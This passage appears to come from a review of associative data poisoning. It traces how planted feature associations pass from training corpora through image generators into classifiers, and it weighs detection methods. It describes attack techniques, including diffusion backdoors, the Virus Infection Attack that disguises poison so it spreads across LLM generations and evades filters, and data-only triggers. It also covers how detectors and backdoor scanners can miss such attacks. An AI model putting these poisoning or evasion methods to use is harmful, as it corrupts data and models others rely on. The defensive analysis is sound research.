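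In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) help explain why high cheekbones are so difficult to measure. They trained generators on CelebA and compared how often each feature appeared in real and generated faces. For clear-cut features, such as being male, the frequencies from their largest diffusion model differed from the real ones by as little as 0.7 percentage points on average. For features that come in degrees, the smallest average difference was 3.3 points. Many faces lie close to the line between high and ordinary cheekbones, so a slight change in the generated images moves many faces across it. Open mouths and lipstick also come in degrees, so three of the four CelebA features that Mohus and colleagues chose are hard to measure reliably.

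Diffusion models may also learn some relationships better than others. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small models on drawings of simple shapes that always followed a rule. The models learned rough rules, such as that the sun and a pole's shadow are on opposite sides of the pole. They broke such rules only once in about 8,000 images, though many images were unusable because a shape was missing. They were much worse at exact rules, such as how long the shadow is for a given height of the sun.

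That result makes DDPM-IP's 0.16 more puzzling. If every man in the poisoned data had high cheekbones, the model could have learned a rough rule that men have them. Yet at the training set's frequencies, an MCC of 0.16 means that nearly half of the generated men lacked high cheekbones. Unclear labels probably explain part of this, since some of the cheekbones labeled "high" in the training data were likely borderline. A test with two clear-cut features would show how much the generator itself weakens the association.

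In the poisoned chest images, 70% of women and 30% of men are ill. If a generator weakened this association to the same degree, the rates would be about 60% and 40% in images from a GAN, or about 54% and 46% in images from a diffusion model. These figures are rough because sex and diagnosis might be easier or harder to learn than cheekbones.

### Associations in web-scale data

CelebA is small and its images are uniform, so findings from it may not apply to large generators. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent sex of people throughout the dataset. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", they calculated the percentage of people in pictures captioned with that word who were labeled as women rather than men. They then used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100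 people for each word and calculated the same percentage.

The two sets of percentages had a correlation of 0.80, so a straight line fitted to the dataset's percentages explained about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's. The 64% measures how predictable the differences between words are, not how much of the bias the model passed on. It could be just as high for a model that halved or doubled all those differences.

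The study also didn't alter any data, so something else could have caused part of the correlation. These versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assume has a similar mix of content. The part of the model that processes prompts was trained on other web data, which probably contains many of the same stereotypes. The experiments by Mohus and colleagues are better evidence of cause and effect, but only for small generators.

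### How the attack differs from generator backdoors

Early backdoors in image generators required control of the training process. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, considered an attacker who trains a model and publishes it for others to download. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and their backdoored model produces a picture the attacker chose whenever that noise contains the trigger. The attacker changes some of the training data, the noise added during training, and the formula that measures the model's errors. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough, but someone who could only contribute images to a dataset could not carry out this attack.

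Later attacks did not have that requirement, so the claim by Mohus and colleagues about "all existing" backdoors is too broad for image generators as well as language models. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) list five earlier attacks that all changed how the model was trained, then show that altering images and captions is enough. They added a small visual pattern to pictures of other things and captioned them as one target class. With 10% of the training set poisoned this way, 73% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated for the target caption contained the pattern, and most of those also showed the wrong object. Image quality for other captions hardly changed. Shan and colleagues likewise did not change the training process when they corrupted single concepts.

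*Backdooring Bias (B²) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closer to associative poisoning. The attacker's poisoned data makes the model produce a biased mix of images when a prompt contains certain ordinary words, though the images still match the prompt. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) extends data-only backdoors to models that generate text and images, so that one trigger influences both. Unlike associative poisoning, both attacks need a trigger.

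Pan and colleagues also found that their generators produced the planted pattern more often than it appeared in the training data. The dataset behind the 73% figure has ten classes, so about half of the training images with the target caption were poisoned, and the generator raised the pattern's frequency from about 50% to 73%. One possible reason is guidance, a setting that pushes a prompted generator towards whatever is most typical of the prompt. Another is that a fixed visual pattern is much easier to learn than the shape of a face. The generators used by Mohus and colleagues had no prompts and therefore no such guidance, so defenders can't assume that a text-to-image model would weaken a planted association as theirs did.

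### How well hidden the attack is

Mohus and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the generated images look normal, each feature is as common as before, and the image-quality scores are similar. The first claim is reasonable for single images, since a man with high cheekbones looks ordinary, but less convincing for a whole batch. If 21% of the faces have high cheekbones and 42% are men, the GANs' average MCCs imply that the poisoning raised the share of men who have high cheekbones from about 15% to 42% and lowered the share of women who do from 26% to 6%. Someone who checked 100 faces for this difference could notice it.

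The main experiments showed no significant differences in feature frequencies between clean and poisoned generators, but this is weak evidence that the frequencies were the same. The frequency of high cheekbones varied from 5.8% to 50.6% between models, so a comparison of ten models with ten others will miss all but a large change. The calculation ensures equal frequencies in the training data, but a generator that reproduces frequencies so poorly may not keep them equal in its output.

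The usual score for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how much the averages of those numbers, and the way they vary together, differ between generated and real images, so a lower score is better. Mohus and colleagues describe the scores of clean and poisoned generators as nearly identical, but their tests show significant differences in three of the six comparisons. On CelebA, Diffusion-GAN scored worse after both attacks. With vanilla and baking soda, the poisoned generators scored better than the clean ones. Neither attack on DDPM-IP made a significant difference.

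FID is also a poor test for this attack. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out that two very different sets of images can get a perfect score if their averages and covariances match. A shifted association changes a covariance, so FID could respond to it. But the usual network produces 2,048 numbers per image, which makes about two million pairs, and FID reduces all of them to one score. The team also compared each generator with its own training set, as a victim would, so a generator that copied the poisoned data perfectly would get an excellent score.

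Mohus and colleagues reply that a significant difference in a laboratory would not expose the attack in practice, because a defender has no clean generators for comparison. That is fair for a developer who trains one model on one copy of the data, but a developer who still has an earlier version of the dataset, or who can train a second generator without the suspect source, does have something to compare. The main attack, which showed most clearly that generators can pass on a planted association, would be especially easy to catch because it replaced more than half of a public dataset and apparently used many of the same photographs several times.

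## Tracing bias from generated data into a classifier

A classifier learns to use features that help it predict the labels in its training data, even if they have nothing to do with what the labels mean. *From Fake to Real* (2023) gives the example of a dataset in which men are over-represented among the smiling faces. A classifier trained on it may label an unsmiling man as smiling because he is a man. Researchers call a feature used this way, here gender, a shortcut. Using a shortcut helps the classifier on data with the same false association but can lead to errors on real cases without that association.

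In the chest-image example, a second team trains a diagnostic classifier on the generated images. If an attacker has linked the disease to women, the classifier can get many labels right by recognising the patient's sex and ignoring the lungs. Whether it does so depends on how well the true signs of disease predict the diagnosis.

### When sex outweighs the true sign

Suppose sex and illness are associated in the generated images with an MCC of 0.4, so that 70% of the women and 30% of the men are ill. A rule that calls every woman ill and every man healthy would be right for 70% of these images. Among real patients in this example, half of each sex are ill, so the same rule would be right 50% of the time.

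The images also contain a true sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung. Suppose the shadow appears in 65% of ill patients and 35% of healthy ones. For a woman without the shadow, being a woman multiplies the odds of illness in the generated data by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, while the missing shadow divides them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. She is therefore more likely to be ill than healthy, and the best classifier for this data uses sex alone to predict illness.

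That classifier is 70% accurate on the generated images, compared with the 65% it would get by using the shadow, so a team that tested it only on generated images would see an improvement. On real patients, it labels every healthy woman as ill and every ill man as healthy, and its accuracy falls from 65% to 50%.

If the shadow is right 80% of the time, it changes the odds of the diagnosis by a factor of 4 and outweighs sex, so the classifier makes the same decisions as one trained on unpoisoned data. With an MCC of 0.2, sex predicts the diagnosis correctly only 60% of the time, so even a shadow that is right 65% of the time outweighs it.

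| How often the true sign is right | Accuracy on real patients, honest data | MCC 0.2 | MCC 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With these even splits, sex takes over when the sign's accuracy is below (1 + MCC)/2.

The calculation assumes that the sign is equally common in ill men and ill women, and equally common in healthy men and healthy women. It also assumes that the classifier can always tell a patient's sex from the image and always picks the more likely diagnosis given its training data. A real classifier may rely on sex more than this idealised one does, because sex is easy to recognise and the classifier learns from a limited number of images.

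The results are all-or-nothing because the sign is equally clear in every patient. If it were instead right 95% of the time in the half of patients with clear images and 65% of the time in the rest, the average would still be 80%. But with an MCC of 0.4, the classifier would use sex for the unclear images, and its accuracy on real patients would fall to 72.5%.

The classifier's probabilities change even when its decisions don't. With the 80% sign and an MCC of 0.4, the classifier would estimate that women without the shadow have a 37% chance of illness and men without it have a 10% chance, when the true figure is 20% for both. A hospital that orders a further test for anyone above 30% would test every woman, but only men with the shadow.

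The damage is harder to see when a disease affects fewer than half of patients, as most diseases do. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and the generated data shows 16% of women and 4% of men as ill, which is again an MCC of 0.2. The true sign appears in 75% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. A classifier trained on unpoisoned data would diagnose everyone with the sign, since 62.5% of them are ill. In the poisoned data, 74% of women with the sign are ill but only 38% of men with it, so the classifier would never diagnose a man. Its accuracy on real patients would fall only from 93% to 91.5%.

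### What has been tested

Mohus and colleagues state that a planted association can spread to classifiers trained on generated data, but they did not test this. They mention downstream classifiers when describing how they divided their datasets, but their experiments use classifiers only to label and count features in generated images. They add that an attacker would have to pick features that matter to the classification, such as a diagnosis and a gender.

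No published test seems to cover the whole chain, from associative poisoning of a training corpus to a classifier's mistakes on real cases. Tests of the insider attacks on shared synthetic data included trained classifiers, but those attacks made the data worse in general and did not shift an association. The evidence for the last step therefore comes from other kinds of attack.

### Biased tables of records

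Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, using tables of records instead of images. They showed a language model 80 example records and asked it for similar ones until they had 5,000. The model picks up patterns from the examples in its prompt without further training. In their scenario, several people contribute examples and one of them is an attacker, so the bias enters through the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't test what a generator learns from a poisoned training corpus, but it does measure how biased synthetic data affects a classifier.

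One of their datasets, Compas, contains US criminal records, which researchers use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The attacker supplied examples of Black defendants who had reoffended and whose records were otherwise unremarkable. The team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the classifier's predicted rates for Black defendants and for everyone else. It also gives the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance where 1 is perfect.

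| Model that generated the records | Gap, no attack | Gap, 30% of examples from attacker | Gap, 60% from attacker | F1, no attack | F1, 60% from attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 12 | 32 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 27 | 35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | 27 | 43 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 34 | 43 | 57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The gap grew for all four models, while the F1 score barely changed. A developer who checked only predictive performance would have missed the attack, as in the example of the rarer disease. The classifiers also reproduced most of the bias in their data. Between no attack and the heaviest one, their gaps grew 0.7 to 1.25 times as much as the gaps in the synthetic records.

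Recasens and colleagues also found that the random forest relied more on race as the attacker's share of the examples rose. When they removed race from the forest's inputs, the gap grew much less, but it still grew, probably because other fields, such as age and prior convictions, partly stood in for race. The builders of an image classifier can't do even this, since a chest image has no column for sex to delete.

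This attack is cruder than associative poisoning. Adding Black reoffenders to the examples changes how common each feature is, so a check of marginal probabilities might reveal the attack. The attacker also needed to control at least 24 of the 80 examples in these tests.

The team then compared four types of classifier on Compas records from Granite-8B:

| Classifier | Gap, no attack | Gap, 60% of examples from attacker |
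|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 52 | 41 |
| Logistic regression | 43 | 53 |
| Gradient boosting | 34 | 38 |
| TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables | 15 | 25 |

The gap grew for three of the four classifiers, so the effect isn't limited to one type. The random forest's gap fell from 52 to 41 points in this comparison but rose from 12 to 29 in the main results, which used the same dataset, generator and number of examples. Either the setups differed in some way or one set of figures is wrong, so a developer can't use this comparison to choose the safest classifier.

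On other datasets, the bias did not always reach the classifier. With bank marketing records, the synthetic data became clearly more biased, but the random forest's gap rose only modestly with one generator and stayed near its starting value with another. With US census income records, the heaviest attack widened the gap in Qwen-70B's synthetic data by 25 points but the classifier's gap by only 2.

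The true features predict income better than reoffending, which may explain some of this. A random forest trained on real records had an F1 score of 0.85 for income and only 0.62 for reoffending, so a false clue had less to add in the income data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the income gap still grew from 10 to 28 points with records generated by Granite-8B.

With diabetes records, the attack narrowed the classifier's gap between age groups. The attacker linked diabetes to people aged 21 to 30, but the disease is more common among older people, so the false association cancelled part of a true one. With Qwen-70B, the gap fell from 37 to 19 points, compared with 29 for a classifier trained on real records. A defender who looked only for large gaps would have mistaken the smaller gap for an improvement.

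### Classifiers trained on a poisoned generator's images

For images, the evidence concerns backdoors. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a faint trigger to the training images of one class, such as aeroplanes, and left the labels correct. A diffusion model trained on these images reproduced the trigger whenever it generated that class. Classifiers trained with the generated images then linked the trigger to the class, so an attacker could make them label a picture of something else as an aeroplane by adding the trigger to it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded about 60% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the trigger.

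Lu and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker trains the generator and publishes it. But these generators were trained in the ordinary way, and only the images were altered. A developer who trained in good faith on the same dataset should therefore end up with a similar generator.

The attack nearly failed when the team fine-tuned an existing model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, instead of training one from scratch. With one of the triggers, the success rate was only 2.5%. Lu and colleagues explain that a model pretrained on a huge number of images does not easily learn a new fine pattern. Stable Diffusion also works on compressed images, which lose fine detail, and its denoising steps tend to smooth away what is left of the trigger. The team strengthened the attack by redesigning the trigger and the formula that guides fine-tuning, but an attacker who can only contribute data can't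 change that formula.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a diffusion model that occasionally produces altered images of one class, at a rate the attacker sets and without a trigger from the user. The team tested the attack on traffic signs, including a new dataset of 40 kinds of US and Canadian sign, and reported high success rates against classifiers trained on the model's output. This attack also requires control over the generator's training.

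A clean generator can instead weaken the effect of poisoned data on a classifier. *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (2023) proposes a defense that replaces each suspect image with a generated variation and trains a new classifier on the variations and an existing classifier's predictions. Most triggers lost their effect, and on one dataset accuracy on clean images fell by only a percentage point. The exception was a pattern covering the whole image, which left traces in the variations that could act as new triggers.

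Compressing images or generating variations of them would offer little protection against a shifted association, such as one between sex and illness. Both remove fine detail, but a patient's sex is visible in the overall shape of the chest, and a variation of an image of an ill woman would normally still show an ill woman.

### The Virus Infection Attack

Poisoned language models can also generate training data for other models, but content planted by ordinary attacks rarely appears in that data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned 2% of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples. They then asked the resulting model general questions that the attacker had not chosen, and measured the infection rate, the share of its answers that contained the planted content. Several ordinary attacks succeeded almost every time a question involved the planted topic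 or trigger, but their infection rates on general questions were mostly well below 1% and never above 1.1%.

The reason is that hardly anyone asks about the planted topic. Liang and colleagues examined about 4.3 million questions from three public datasets, and in every case, at most 0.24% of them concerned the topics they had tested. Adding more poisoned data doesn't help the attacker, who still can't choose the questions.

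The Virus Infection Attack overcomes this by hiding the planted statement inside ordinary answers to unrelated questions, so the model learns to insert it almost anywhere. The paper's text gives an infection rate of up to 70%, but its detailed results for false claims and slanted opinions range from 0.16% to 88%, depending on the embedding method. When a language model wrote linking sentences to disguise the statement, the rates were 14% to 58%. For backdoors, the basic version of the attack reached 22% to 67%.

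These rates overstate the damage somewhat, because an answer counts as infected if it contains the planted statement, even if the rest contradicts it. In some of the published samples, the model gives a false value for a mathematical constant and then corrects it. Making the poison spread can also weaken the attack on the first model. One backdoor's success rate there fell from 100% to 18.5%, although using half of the poison in the ordinary way restored it.

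The team also trained a series of models, each on the previous one's answers. Ordinary poison became much less effective after the first model, while the Virus Infection Attack stayed effective for all five generations. A filter for sudden runs of improbable text caught 87% of crudely inserted statements but only 29% of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples.

This study tested only language models, not classifiers, but its finding about questions is relevant to the chest images. Ordinary poison fails to spread because few questions touch on its topic. Every generated chest image, however, shows a patient of some sex with some diagnosis, so an association between the two can appear throughout the synthetic data without any special method to spread it. This may also be why student language models inherited stereotypes from generated stories in the experiments by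 Cho and colleagues, where the stereotype influenced every story the teacher model wrote.

### Bias without an attacker

Synthetic data can carry bias into a classifier even without tampering. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a test in which a classifier has to tell which of several datasets an image came from. It was right 82.0% of the time in the reference test and 77.6% of the time on images from diffusion models trained on those datasets, so the generated images kept most of what distinguishes the datasets.

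With no attack, the random forest trained on Compas records that Qwen-70B generated had a gap of 34 points, compared with 13 for one trained on real records. This excess of 21 points is nearly as large as the 23 points that the heaviest attack added, so a biased classifier is poor evidence that anyone poisoned the data.

It is less clear whether bias grows when developers repeatedly train on generated data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that generators over-represent the most common kinds of example, and that each round of training on their output compounds the bias of the last. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) reports more mixed results from experiments that added generated images to a classifier's training data over several rounds, using coloured digits and two sets of photographs. The change in bias depended on the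 dataset, the classifier's design, how much bias it had been exposed to, and the generator's quality.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) examines a similar problem in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models often take shared words as a sign that it does. Synthetic examples contained more shared words than the originals and linked them more strongly to the answer "follows". Models trained on the synthetic examples did almost as well as others on ordinary tests but somewhat worse on a test designed to expose the shortcut. The paper concludes that the reinforced bias would probably not cause significant problems.

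The outcome over many rounds depends on whether each generator strengthens or weakens the association. If each one halves it, an MCC of 0.4 falls to 0.05 after three rounds. If each one strengthens it even slightly, the association keeps growing without further action by an attacker.

### What weakens the bias on the way

**The generator** usually weakens the association. In one test by Mohus and colleagues, GANs roughly halved an association and diffusion models cut it to a fifth. The same reductions would lower an MCC of 0.4 to 0.2 or 0.08 in the generated chest images. At either level, a classifier that could use a sign that is right 65% of the time would ignore sex and keep its accuracy. But some generators strengthen a planted pattern, so a defender should measure the association in the generated images instead of assuming it has weakened.

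**Real data** dilutes a false association because it doesn't hold in real patients. If half of the classifier's training images are generated and the rest are clean real ones with the same even split, an MCC of 0.4 falls to 0.2. For the 65% sign, it would be enough for real images to make up just over a quarter of the training set. This doesn't work if the real images come from the poisoned corpus used to train the generator.

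Diluting generated data with real images also helps much less against a trigger, because the real images don't contain it. Lu and colleagues followed the usual practice of adding generated images to real ones, and their attack was still about as effective as poisoning the classifier's data directly. *From Fake to Real* warns that mixing can even create a new shortcut, because a classifier can learn the differences between real and synthetic images. For example, if most of the images of ill patients are synthetic, the classifier may mistake the generator's visual quirks for signs of disease.

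**Rebalancing** means selecting data so that each group has the same rate of the outcome. Recasens and colleagues tried this on the examples they gave to the language models, when 30% of the examples came from the attacker. On Compas, it reduced the classifier's gap from 27 to 14 points with Mixtral-8x7B, but only from 43 to 36 with Qwen-70B. Randomly selecting the same number of examples reduced the gaps to 20 and 39, so part of the benefit may have come from using fewer examples. Instructing Qwen-70B to balance the outcomes itself reduced the gap to 5 points, but the classifier's F1 score fell to 0.39.

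A team could rebalance the chest images after generating them, but only if it knew to balance them by sex. With an MCC of 0.4, it would have to discard 4,000 of every 10,000 images to leave equal numbers of ill and healthy patients of each sex.

**Strong true features** reduce what the classifier gains from a shortcut. If sharper images raised the accuracy of the true sign from 65% to 75%, an attacker would need an MCC above 0.5 instead of 0.3 to make the classifier follow sex alone. This protection applies when about half the patients have the disease. In the example of the rarer disease, the sign was right 93% of the time, but an MCC of 0.2 still stopped the classifier from diagnosing the disease in men.

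## Testing datasets and generators for poisoning

An association can weaken or strengthen as it passes from the corpus to the generator to the classifier, so a defender can't rely on testing only one of them. The table lists the tests in the order a defender can run them. The first four need only data, and the last two need a trained model.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
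| Sample counts | Added, missing or duplicated records | Replaced or relabelled records |
| Marginal probabilities | A feature that has become more or less common | Changes that cancel out |
| Joint probabilities of feature pairs | Unusual associations between labelled features | Unlabelled features, and patterns involving three or more features |
| Comparison with a reference set | Associations that differ from those in trusted data | Shifts too small for the reference set to measure |
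| Inspection of the generator | Associations that reached its output, and some backdoors | Associations that this generator weakened, and well-hidden backdoors |
| Classifier tested on real data, by group | Errors that fall mainly on one group | Groups that nobody recorded, and triggers absent from the test data |

### Counts, marginals and pairs

Mohus and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into three levels by what a defender would need to know to detect them. They imagine a simple detector that compares statistics of the clean dataset with those of the suspect one. A level-0 attack changes the number of samples, so the detector needs only the original count. A level-1 attack changes how common one feature is, so the detector needs every feature's marginal probability. A level-2 attack, such as associative poisoning, changes how often two features occur together without changing their marginal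 probabilities, so the detector needs the joint probabilities of every pair.

In the chest-image corpus, an attacker who adds 1,250 ill women and 1,250 healthy men raises the total from 10,000 to 12,500. An attacker who instead replaces 500 healthy men with ill women keeps the total the same but raises the shares of women and of ill patients from 50% to 55%. The engineer who alters 1,000 diagnoses changes neither the total nor those shares, but raises the share of ill women from 25% to 30%. Counting is still worthwhile, especially if it is done separately for each source and includes a count of duplicates, because an attacker who runs short of suitable images may reuse some.

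Mohus and colleagues' formula makes the detector's work proportional to N × M at level 1 and N × M² at level 2, where N is the number of samples and M the number of features. The level-2 work therefore grows quadratically with the number of features, much more slowly than the exponential growth they describe in concluding that a level-2 detector is infeasible in practice. CelebA has 40 labelled attributes, which make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Checking every pair across its 121,599 training images takes about 95 million steps, or a few seconds on a laptop. Even 1,000 features would make only 499,500 pairs.

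The number of tests grows exponentially if the defender tests larger and larger groups of features. Forty features make 9,880 groups of three and more than a trillion groups of any size. Groups of three can matter, because an attacker could link the disease to women in images from one scanner and to men in images from another, and the overall table of sex against diagnosis would look normal. A defender can test every group of three, but with larger groups, too little data becomes a problem before too little computing power does. Ten yes-or-no features divide 10,000 images into 1,024 combinations, with about ten images in each.

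Mohus and colleagues argue more convincingly that an attacker can choose a feature nobody has labelled. Their detector also needs statistics from clean data, which many defenders don't have. A defender who finds an unusual pair still has to work out whether someone planted it.

### False alarms

Suppose a defender tests 780 pairs of features and flags any association that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If none of the features are associated, the defender will still flag about 39 pairs (780 × 0.05). The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00006. The chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%.

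This correction makes the test only slightly less sensitive in a large dataset. With 10,000 images and evenly split features, it raises the smallest MCC that the test would flag from about 0.02 to 0.04. The engineer's altered diagnoses produce an MCC of 0.2, so the test would still flag them.

Natural associations cause far more false alarms than chance does. In a dataset as large as CelebA's training set, an MCC of only 0.006 passes the 5% threshold, and many facial attributes are linked much more strongly than that. A defender could easily get hundreds of flags that reflect real associations rather than poisoning. Testing for independence is therefore of little use on most real datasets, and the defender has to test instead whether the association between features differs from the one in honest data.

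### How large and how clean a reference set must be

A reference set is a small set of real data whose origin is trusted. The defender calculates the MCC of each pair of features in both the reference set and the dataset being tested, then tests the difference. This table gives the approximate number of reference images needed to detect a shift in a 10,000-image corpus four times out of five, when the features are evenly split.

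| Shift in MCC | Testing one pair chosen in advance | Testing all 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 620 |
| 0.1 | 850 | 3,100 |
| 0.05 | 4,600 | More than 100,000 |

The last figure is so large because the corpus itself is too small to measure such a slight shift reliably under the stricter threshold. A team that suspects a particular pair, such as sex and diagnosis, should therefore specify that pair before looking at the results. Rare features need more images than the table shows.

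The reference set also has to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five classifier defences that rely on a small set of trusted data. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images with 100 clean reference images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Poisoning 10 of the 1,000 reference images used by a method for recognising backdoored models cut its performance from near-perfect to 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

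Comparing associations should be less fragile. Altering 1% of a reference set with evenly split features changes an MCC by only about 0.02. Drawing the reference set from the suspect corpus is a greater danger, because both would then contain the same false association. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting wrong labels but did little better than chance when an attacker had subtly changed only the image. Their selection method picked out entirely clean subsets under many attacks, but it relies on poisoned data being hard to predict from clean data. That may not hold when the poison consists of genuine images in skewed proportions.

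For the chest images, a second hospital could supply several hundred consecutive recent images, so that nobody selects which patients to include. Two radiologists could then diagnose each image. The two hospitals' patients need to be similar, because data from a clinic that treats mostly older people will contain different associations even without poisoning. Mohus and colleagues consider a guaranteed clean dataset unrealistic, but this comparison requires only that the same attacker is unlikely to have altered both datasets in the same way.

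A team without a reference set can compare its sources with one another. If sex and diagnosis are linked in the open dataset but not in the hospital's images, the team has a reason to investigate. This takes almost no effort, but it misses poisoning by an attacker who can alter every source.

### Unlabelled features and natural associations

A classifier can supply some of the missing labels. The defender should use the same classifier on the corpus and the reference set, so that its errors affect both.

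That still requires somebody to think of the feature. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that match images with text. It compares how often things appear in the images a model ranks highest for a concept with how often they appear overall. In one dataset, it found that "person" was associated with white shirts, young girls and smiling. A defender could adapt the idea to compare images of ill and healthy patients, though it can find only features that the software recognises.

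No calculation on the data alone can show whether an association is planted, because the same numbers can arise in different ways. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes this argument about spurious features in general. It recommends running several narrow tests, each of which rules out one suspected explanation, and recording the assumption behind each result.

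*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses one such test, which measures an association before and after holding a suspected common cause constant. Suppose illness is linked to portable scanners. Hospitals use these for patients too ill to stand, so the team could limit the comparison to patients from the same ward. The ward explains the link if it disappears, but the team needs another explanation if most of it remains.

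Clinicians can help by deciding which associations are plausible. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist for clinicians to flag variables that are unlikely to cause an outcome but may occur with it because of how a hospital works. Clinicians should write down what they expect before they see the results, since it is easy to invent a reason for an association afterwards.

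### Filters for individual samples

Many detection methods look for individual poisoned samples. Spectral signatures use the activations, or internal numbers, that a trained model produces for each sample. The method finds the direction v in which the activations within a class vary most, then gives each sample a score:

score = ((activations − class average) · v)²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this approach suits backdoors because poisoned samples share a trigger, so the model represents them in similar ways. Their representations therefore share a direction that those of clean samples lack. Activation clustering instead divides the samples in each class into two groups and checks whether one looks poisoned.

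These methods have much less to find when an attacker shifts an association, since every image can be genuine and only the proportions wrong. Mohus and colleagues argue on similar grounds that outlier filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering would miss associative poisoning, though they didn't test this. The argument is weaker when the attacker changes labels, because a healthy woman labelled as ill may stand out among the patients who really are ill.

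These methods also perform poorly against some other attacks on generative models. In *VAGUEGAN* (2025), spectral signatures detected only 10.5% of the poisoned samples in an image generator's training data, and 70% of the samples they flagged were clean.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested attacks without a trigger. She fine-tuned three small models on 1,200 examples, some of which paired an ordinary request with insecure code. When 60 examples were poisoned, spectral signatures on the best model caught about 17 of them and wrongly flagged about 100 clean ones. Activation clustering sometimes did badly even without an attack, and one version flagged 61% of a clean dataset. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) explains that a method that divides samples into two groups will do so whether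 or not any are poisoned. A defender therefore needs a rule for ignoring ordinary splits and needs to test the method on clean data.

Improta got better results from a program that scans for known kinds of insecure code. It caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. The program searched for the specific harm the attacker wanted to cause, while the other two methods searched for anything unusual. A defender worried about the link between sex and diagnosis should likewise start by counting how often each sex appears with each diagnosis.

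### Inspecting the generator

The team can repeat the pair tests on the generator's output, using a classifier to label several thousand generated images. This shows which associations survived training. The corpus may still be poisoned even if the output looks normal. A diffusion model that passes on a fifth of an association would reduce an MCC of 0.2 to 0.04, and another generator trained on the same data might pass on much more. Liang and colleagues found that planted content rarely appears in answers to general questions, so a generator with a backdoor can also produce clean-looking output.

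A defender looking for backdoors has to examine the model itself. Reese and colleagues compare two approaches from the TrojAI programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, was arguably more successful but takes much more computing. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods unworkable for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

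One newer method, a scanner from Microsoft, narrows the search by getting a language model to reproduce text it has memorised, then looking for likely triggers in that text. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that one of their backdoored models had memorised its poisoned examples. This suggests that Microsoft's scanner could miss some backdoors. Their method trains a trusted model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts that the copy never learned to handle, including those close to the trigger.

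They tested eight backdoors on 518 groups of prompts, which they ranked by how much the two models differed. On a scale where 1 means a perfect top ten, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a defender with a less suitable collection might do worse. The method would probably also miss a shifted association, because such a shift affects ordinary prompts and the trusted model would learn to copy it.

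*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on five backdoors in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. Half the prompts contained a trigger, and accuracy ranged from 52.7%, barely better than guessing, to 99.3%. The four earlier detectors all did worst on one of the newest attacks, where their best score was 89.3%. Li and colleagues' own detector, which learns from clean prompts how an image normally develops during generation and flags prompts that make it develop differently, scored 96.8% on that attack.

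These detectors check one prompt at a time and can reveal a backdoor only when a prompt contains its trigger, so they are more useful for monitoring a generator in use than for approving it beforehand. Triggers are also much rarer in practice than in this experiment. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary prompts and one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the operator would get about 200 false alarms for every real one.

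### Testing the classifier by group

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first finds attributes linked to a label in the training data, then tests which of them the classifier relies on. The second step is needed because an association in the training data doesn't necessarily affect the classifier.

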